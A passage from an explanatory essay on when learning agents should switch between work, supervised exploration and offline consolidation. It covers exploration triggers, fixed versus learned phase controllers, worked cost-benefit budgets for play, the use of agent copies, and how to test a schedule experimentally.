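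A threshold for D is hard to choose by hand because D's size depends on how the game awards points and can shrink as the agent learns. The software therefore keeps adjusting the threshold so that exploration starts at a target rate, such as once in 100 steps. A bandit algorithm can choose the target rate and the length of the exploration periods from a short list of options, based on the scores the agent gets with each.

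Pîslar and colleagues tried two ways of exploring, random moves and the novelty reward from random network distillation. With both, exploring for part of a game gave better overall results than exploring for single steps or whole games. The total amount of exploration did not predict the score well. One comparison, on Frostbite and Gravitar, used games in which agents explored for 10 per cent of the time, always in periods of ten steps. A blind trigger spaced these periods evenly, while the informed trigger concentrated them in some parts of the game and put almost none in others. The agent with the informed trigger learned to score more.

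No trigger was best in every game. In a comparison of more variants, the informed trigger clearly beat its blind equivalent only in Frostbite. In Phoenix, only one agent that explored with random moves got past a mediocre strategy, and it used a blind trigger. Its bandits changed how often and how long it explored as training went on. Exploring at the start of each episode reliably helped in some games and hurt in others. With three runs per game, smaller differences could be due to chance.

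The scores came from separate tests in which the agent only exploited, so they measure how much it had learned and leave out the points it lost while exploring. This is reasonable for a game, but it makes the study poor evidence that an agent should experiment on customers at work. The study is more useful as a guide to play. During a play session, the agent can use its existing skills to reach an unfamiliar place and only then start experimenting. Pîslar and colleagues note that combining exploitation and exploration in this way can take an agent to places it would not reach by either alone.

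### Triggers for a whole phase

Designers face the same choice of triggers for phases that last hours. In the 2013 proposal, the machine plays when it is idle or stuck and dreams when its supervisor leaves. Steunebrink and colleagues also expect that the machine will have to dream when its buffers are full. A designer could also use a clock to trigger a change of phase.

| Trigger | Advantage | How it goes wrong |
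|---|---|---|
| Clock | People can plan around it | The agent plays when it has nothing to learn |
| Idleness | Play displaces no work | A busy agent never plays |
| Uncertainty | The agent explores where it has something to learn | Exploration starts in the middle of a job, or because of mere noise |
| Full buffer | No records get lost | The agent needs to dream just when demand is highest |

Uncertainty is the most appealing trigger in theory, but it is the hardest to use well. A large discrepancy between what the agent expected and what happened can come from chance alone, as when it counts on heads and the coin lands tails, so a run of bad luck can start a pointless exploration session. An overconfident agent may never set off the trigger because it underestimates its own uncertainty. The adjustable threshold keeps the rate of exploration constant, so unless something lowers the target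 rate, an agent that has learned nearly everything will go on exploring as often as a beginner.

An agent should request time to dream before its buffer is full. The household robot described earlier had room for 1,000 events and fell behind by 100 an hour. If it makes the request when it has stored 800, it has two hours to finish its job and put down anything it is holding. More storage would give the family more choice about when to let it dream, but the robot would still have the same number of events to process.

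These triggers can serve different purposes. When the agent is uncertain during work, it can add an entry to its list of things to try without changing what it does for the customer. Supervised play can run at set hours, with more during idle time if a supervisor is free. The buffer determines the latest time for the next dream. A fixed timetable gives up some flexibility, but the work on batched bandits suggests that the loss need not be large.

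### Fixed and learned controllers

Some part of the system has to read these signals and make the switch. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that today's AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment because human engineers do the switching for them. Engineers decide when a model learns from text, when it learns from rewards and when training stops. The three researchers propose building this role into the agent as a controller called System M. It would direct System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting.

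System M connects and disconnects the agent's other parts based on a few summary signals, without processing camera images or motor commands itself. Some signals describe the agent's own learning, such as its prediction errors, its uncertainty and how fast it is improving. Others are built-in alarms for things like heights and approaching objects, and a robot also has readings from its body, such as its energy level. To put a robot to sleep, System M would cut off its senses and motors but leave its memory and both learning systems running. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animal brains do much the same.

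Dupoux and colleagues propose that the switching rules stay fixed throughout the agent's life, as evolution fixes them in an animal, while the agent learns everything else. Fixing the rules helps with safety, because the agent can't learn to skip its supervised hours. But good rules have to be found first. For this they suggest an outer optimisation process modelled on evolution, which would have to judge each set of rules by how well whole agents turn out. They offer System M only as a blueprint.

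In *Simulating Human Cognition*, Su (2026) proposes that the agent learn the schedule itself. A regular signal, the heartbeat, prompts a language-model agent to choose its next activity even if nobody has asked it for anything. At each beat, a scheduler checks waiting tasks, available memory, new messages and unresolved problems, then decides whether to carry out a task, recall an earlier case, analyse a failure or dream. In dream mode, the agent takes no outside input, though an urgent message wakes it at once. It condenses its logs, replays past events with different choices and can set itself goals for later.

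Su reports that the scheduler learned its choices from past logs and could take on new kinds of activity. But the logs contain only schedules the agent has tried, so if it has never dreamed at midday, the scheduler can't learn from them whether that would help. Su's design partly addresses this by choosing activities at random when the familiar ones look poor.

Delayed rewards are a harder problem for a learned scheduler. A dream takes time tonight, and its benefit appears next week as slightly better work. A scheduler that credits whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived will learn to work more and dream less. Su recognises that feedback can take from hours to years and proposes retraining the scheduler when it comes, but that still requires working out which of many earlier dreams produced the benefit.

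Waking the agent at any moment also requires care. If a customer interrupts the agent while it is rewriting a copy of its notes, it loses only some time. If the agent is halfway through changing its weights, the system must restore the saved version before the agent answers.

A sensible compromise is to fix the rules that protect people and let the agent learn the rest. For example, ordinary software could block play sessions until a supervisor logs in, while a bandit algorithm chooses between sessions of one, two or four hours. Pîslar and colleagues recommend giving such an algorithm only a handful of settings to choose from. They found that two bandit algorithms running together adapted well but could sometimes make results worse, because each one's choices obscured the effects of the other's.

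### A budget for play

A designer can use simple arithmetic to estimate whether play is worth its cost. In an invented example, an agent's work is worth 100 an hour, a supervisor costs 40 an hour, and each hour of play adds 0.5 to the value of every later hour of work.

If the agent plays in idle time, an hour of play costs only the supervisor's 40. At a gain of 0.5 per hour of work, the agent recovers that cost after 40 / 0.5 = 80 hours of work, or 10 eight-hour days. If play displaces work, the hour costs 140, and recovering that takes 280 hours, or 35 days.

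What the agent learns may also go out of date. Suppose the gain fades by 1 per cent with each hour of work. After h hours, the total gain from one hour of play is

0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^(h−1)) = 50 × (1 − 0.99^h).

The total gain never exceeds 50. For play in idle time, the gain still outweighs the loss, but only after about 161 hours instead of 80. For play that displaces work, it never does, because the loss is 140. The gain could exceed that loss only if it faded by less than about 0.36 per cent an hour. An assistant that makes bookings on websites redesigned every month should therefore play mainly when it is idle.

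An agent usually learns less from later hours of play than from the first. Suppose the gains don't fade, but each hour of play adds 10 per cent less than the one before, and the agent has 1,000 hours of work ahead. The first hour brings in 500 and the 13th about 141. If play displaces work, the agent should stop after 13 hours. In idle time it should stop after 24, because the next hour would bring in less than 40. In general, it should stop when the gain from another hour, multiplied by the hours of work left, is less than the cost. An agent due for replacement next week should therefore hardly play.

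The same calculation should include harm from accidents. If an hour of play has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing 20,000, that risk adds an average of 20 to the hour's cost, and the break-even point for idle-time play rises from 80 hours to 120. Averaging in this way is adequate only for accidents that money can repair.

The calculation is most sensitive to the 0.5 figure, which the designer has to guess until it has been measured. If the true value is 0.05, idle-time play takes 800 hours to break even.

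### Copies that play while others work

Agents can divide their time differently if one can play on behalf of many. The essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that sleep and play make up for limits that machines don't have. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat can start with the trained network of an earlier robot cat and adjust to its own body within seconds or minutes. Robots can also pool their experience directly, while people can pass on only what they can put into words. Gwern writes that a server farm can do the processing involved in dreaming while the robots keep operating.

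Suppose 100 copies of the agent in the budget work while another copy plays. If running the extra copy costs 10 an hour, an hour of play costs 50, including the supervisor. That hour of play raises the value of each working copy's output by 0.5 an hour, or 50 an hour in total, so it pays for itself after one hour of work. A single agent that alternates between work and play would take longer to recover the cost of its play.

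Copies change which machine explores and consolidates, and when, but they don't remove the need for either. Gwern goes further on curiosity, suggesting that a large group of machines may not need any curious members. Each could be certain of a different hypothesis and act on it "until success or destruction", after which the shared model learns from the result. This is posterior sampling, with a separate agent for each draw. It would be efficient in a simulation, but if the agents were serving customers, those who got an agent with a bad hypothesis would receive worse service so that everyone else's could improve.

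Gwern also cites GPT-4 as a model that performs very well without having such drives built in. This is good evidence that a machine can be useful without playing or sleeping. But the Work-Play-Dream proposal is about machines that have to keep learning while they work, which GPT-4 didn't have to do.

The synchronisation problem that Steunebrink and colleagues foresaw is most serious for copies that change their weights. For the earlier robot with one adjustable weight, averaging the weights of a copy trained on trays and a copy trained on pouring gives a weight that is wrong for both tasks. Gwern suggests pooling raw experience and training one shared model, which avoids this problem but requires transmitting the recordings, and a family may not want video of its kitchen to leave the house.

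The copies must also wait for the shared model to change. Qiao and Wu mention distributed systems that can exchange logs or receive updates only when a connection is available, and their measure also applies to these copies. A long wait does a lot of harm to a new group of agents, but little to one that already has far more experience than it will gather before the next update. Copies that learn only through written notes are easier to synchronise.

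The 2013 paper also raises an ethical concern, without giving details. The concern may be that a copy with its own experiences might have interests, in which case it would matter whether people created it for dangerous experiments and deleted it afterwards. If such machines can have interests at all, the most troubling case would be the agents that Gwern imagines pursuing a hypothesis to destruction.

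The best reason for an individual agent to play is that some knowledge is useful to only one user. A thousand robots can learn how to grip a wet cup, but only the robot in a particular house can learn that the cellar door sticks or that the baby wakes when the dishwasher runs. Gwern expects machines that have trained in many varied settings to pick up such details quickly as they work. This is plausible for the door, which the robot notices the first time it pulls the handle, but less plausible for anything the robot would discover only by doing something it has no reason to do at work.

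Under this budget, local play can take months to produce a net benefit. If an hour of play in one house adds only 0.1 to the value of each later hour of work there, the robot must work 400 hours to make up for play in idle time, or 1,400 hours if the play displaces work. At three hours of work a day, that takes more than four months in the first case and 15 in the second. A designer who can run copies of the agent should therefore use them to learn general skills, and give each agent short sessions of local play, mostly soon after it arrives, when it knows least about the house and has the longest time to benefit.

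### Testing a schedule

An experiment could settle much of this for a particular agent. The designer would start several identical copies, assign them at random to different schedules for a month, and then compare them on new work. One group would follow the full schedule, while the others would each lack something. Suppose the results were:

| Schedule in the first month | Value of each later work hour |
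|---|---|
| Work, play and dream | 110 |
| Work and dream | 104 |
| Work and play | 102 |
| Work only | 100 |

In this invented case, play adds 6 for an agent that dreams and only 2 for one that doesn't, presumably because the second agent loses most of its discoveries. A test without the work-only group would not show this difference. Another group should do the same amount of exploring as the first, but scattered through its work, to measure the effect of the separation itself. The customers in the test should be simulated or should have agreed to take part.

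All groups must use the same amount of computation. If the agents that don't play sit idle while the others play, better results from the agents that play might show only that more computation helps. The idle agents should use that computation for something useful, such as thinking longer about each job. The supervisor should also spend the same number of hours on each group, and could check ordinary work in the groups without play.

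The test has to be large enough to detect a realistic gain. Suppose the value of a work hour varies with a standard deviation of 20, and ten hours of play are expected to add 5. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250 hours of work.

Detecting the 0.5 from a single hour of play would take about 25,000 hours. These figures assume that the hours are independent, but hours from the same agent are not, since one false note can spoil all of them. Ten agents working 25 hours each are therefore much better than one agent working 250.

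The designer should count harm in every phase, including the month of play, and keep counting until late complaints have had time to arrive. Serious accidents may be too rare to appear during the test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once in 1,000 hours, a group would need about 3,000 hours without one. A shorter test can count near misses, and can place hazards in the copy of the system to record which agents fail to avoid them. The designer should also decide how much weight to give each kind of harm before seeing the results. Otherwise it will be tempting to play down the harm done by the agent that worked best.
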